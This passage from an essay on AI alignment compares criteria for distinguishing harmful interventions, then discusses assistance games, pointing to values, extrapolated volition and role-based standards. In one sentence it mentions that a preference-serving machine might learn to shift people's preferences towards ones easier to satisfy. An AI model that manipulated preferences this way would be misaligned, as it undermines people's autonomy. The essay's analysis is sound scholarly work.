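| Piercing | A model of a typical person and of their ordinary abilities | Surgery and stabbing; teaching and indoctrination; food and poison if the reference class is wrong |
| Typical bodily function | Reference classes, biological goals and a time horizon | Teaching and indoctrination; rescue and abduction if the captive stays healthy |
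| Survival | A time horizon | Teaching and indoctrination; rescue and abduction if the captive lives as long as before |
| Empowerment | A time horizon, and a choice of which outcomes to count separately | Teaching and indoctrination, unless the choice of outcomes happens to favour teaching |
| Valid consent | Rules about disclosure, threats and capacity | Teaching and indoctrination; rescue and abduction |
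| Counterfactual harm | The person's utility for each outcome, and a default | Teaching and indoctrination if the lesson changes the pupil's utilities |
| Hypothetical consent | Which imagined version of the person to ask, and which of their wishes run deep | Teaching and indoctrination if the lesson changes what the pupil would agree to |

A criterion can sort one pair of cases correctly and still fail on a close variant. Survival, for example, separates surgery from stabbing but not organ donation from organ theft. Even so, the middle column of the table shows that most criteria assume little about values. Only counterfactual harm needs a value for every outcome, and the person affected can supply those values. The argument that a criterion needs a full account of values is strongest for teaching, where every criterion in the table sometimes fails. When an intervention changes the values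 people use to judge it, we can't simply defer to their judgment.

### Stating values and pointing to them

Step 5 is also ambiguous. A criterion may depend fully on human values while containing only a pointer to them. A nurse can follow the instruction "give the patient what the doctor prescribes" without a list of every drug and dose, because the instruction draws on everything the doctor knows. Similarly, "do what this patient decides" uses all her values without stating any of them.

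AI researchers formalise this idea as the *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing at first what that utility is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains it with a robot babysitter that takes children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday, the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to take them. A robot following a fixed order would go anyway, but one trying to serve her unknown wishes would treat the barricade as evidence of what she wants. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the trip, and thinks there is a 1% chance she would barricade the door if she did and a 90% chance if she didn't. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence that she wants the trip falls to about 4%.

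A pointer can be wrong or incomplete, though. The children in the example are also struggling and saying that they don't want to go, but the robot's goal refers only to their mother's wishes, so whoever wrote it had already decided whose wishes count. The robot also needs a theory of how behaviour reveals wishes. The same evidence would fit a theory that the mother longs for the trip and consistently acts against her own wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler theories can't rule out this kind of "anti-rational" explanation. We reject it because we know roughly what mothers want, so some knowledge of human values has to go into the pointer.

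Some forum critics conclude that we can't avoid *extrapolation*, or working out what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal of this kind, *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which AI systems would follow what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such a principle into practice.

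The critics are right that when an unconscious patient has left no instructions, someone has to guess what the patient would say. But that guess concerns one decision by one person. Needing to make it doesn't show that anyone must extrapolate what all of humanity would want about everything, which is a much larger task.

Extrapolation helps least when values themselves change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's values drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new preferences are in no sense better informed than the old ones. A machine that served only a person's current preferences might also learn to shift them towards something easier to satisfy.

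### A doctor's standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, rather than with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to an ideal of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people are much more likely to agree on standards like these than on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

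Medicine has long worked roughly this way. A surgeon's role requires explaining the serious risks, getting permission, keeping to the operation the patient agreed to and stopping if she withdraws consent. In an emergency, the role also permits treatment that nobody has agreed to. A surgeon can meet these standards with the singer without an opinion on how much a voice is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that helps someone facing a hard choice make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best.

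Role standards also separate some acts that look alike when described only as flows and causes. The organ thief and the transplant surgeon do almost the same thing to a body, but no fair negotiation would create a role for the thief. The negotiation has to be fair because a country that sterilises prisoners by force also gives its prison doctors a role, with rules and procedures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reject that role because they want standards to be justifiable to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Where no real agreement exists, they would allow standards that people would hypothetically accept. Both ideas are sensible, but applying "reasonably" to this case means excluding the government's reasons and admitting the prisoner's, and we can't do that by describing the negotiation without some view about which reasons are good.

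The standards also take more knowledge to apply than to state. The English test of "best interests" is short enough to print on a card, but the several judges who applied it to F drew on most of what they knew about pregnancy, sex, illness and dignity. A machine given only the wording could not apply the test. The critic can therefore argue that the standard still depends on a full account of values, held by the people who interpret it.

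That is largely true, but it doesn't mean anybody has to write the account down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers already train AI assistants on people's judgements about whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. They see this as teaching a role's standards by example, although developers usually describe it as matching people's preferences. A medical system could learn from decisions like F's in the same way. It would then rely on the judges' values, including any errors, and its designers would need to check how it handled cases unlike those it learned from.

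Teaching is a harder case for role standards than surgery. Most patients with a tumour want roughly the same thing from a surgeon, but parents in one school district may want a teacher to do opposite things. The pupils, whose values the teacher will help to form, are too young to help negotiate the standards. The adults might still agree on standards that tell the teacher exactly what to do, but those standards could require the teacher to indoctrinate the pupils.
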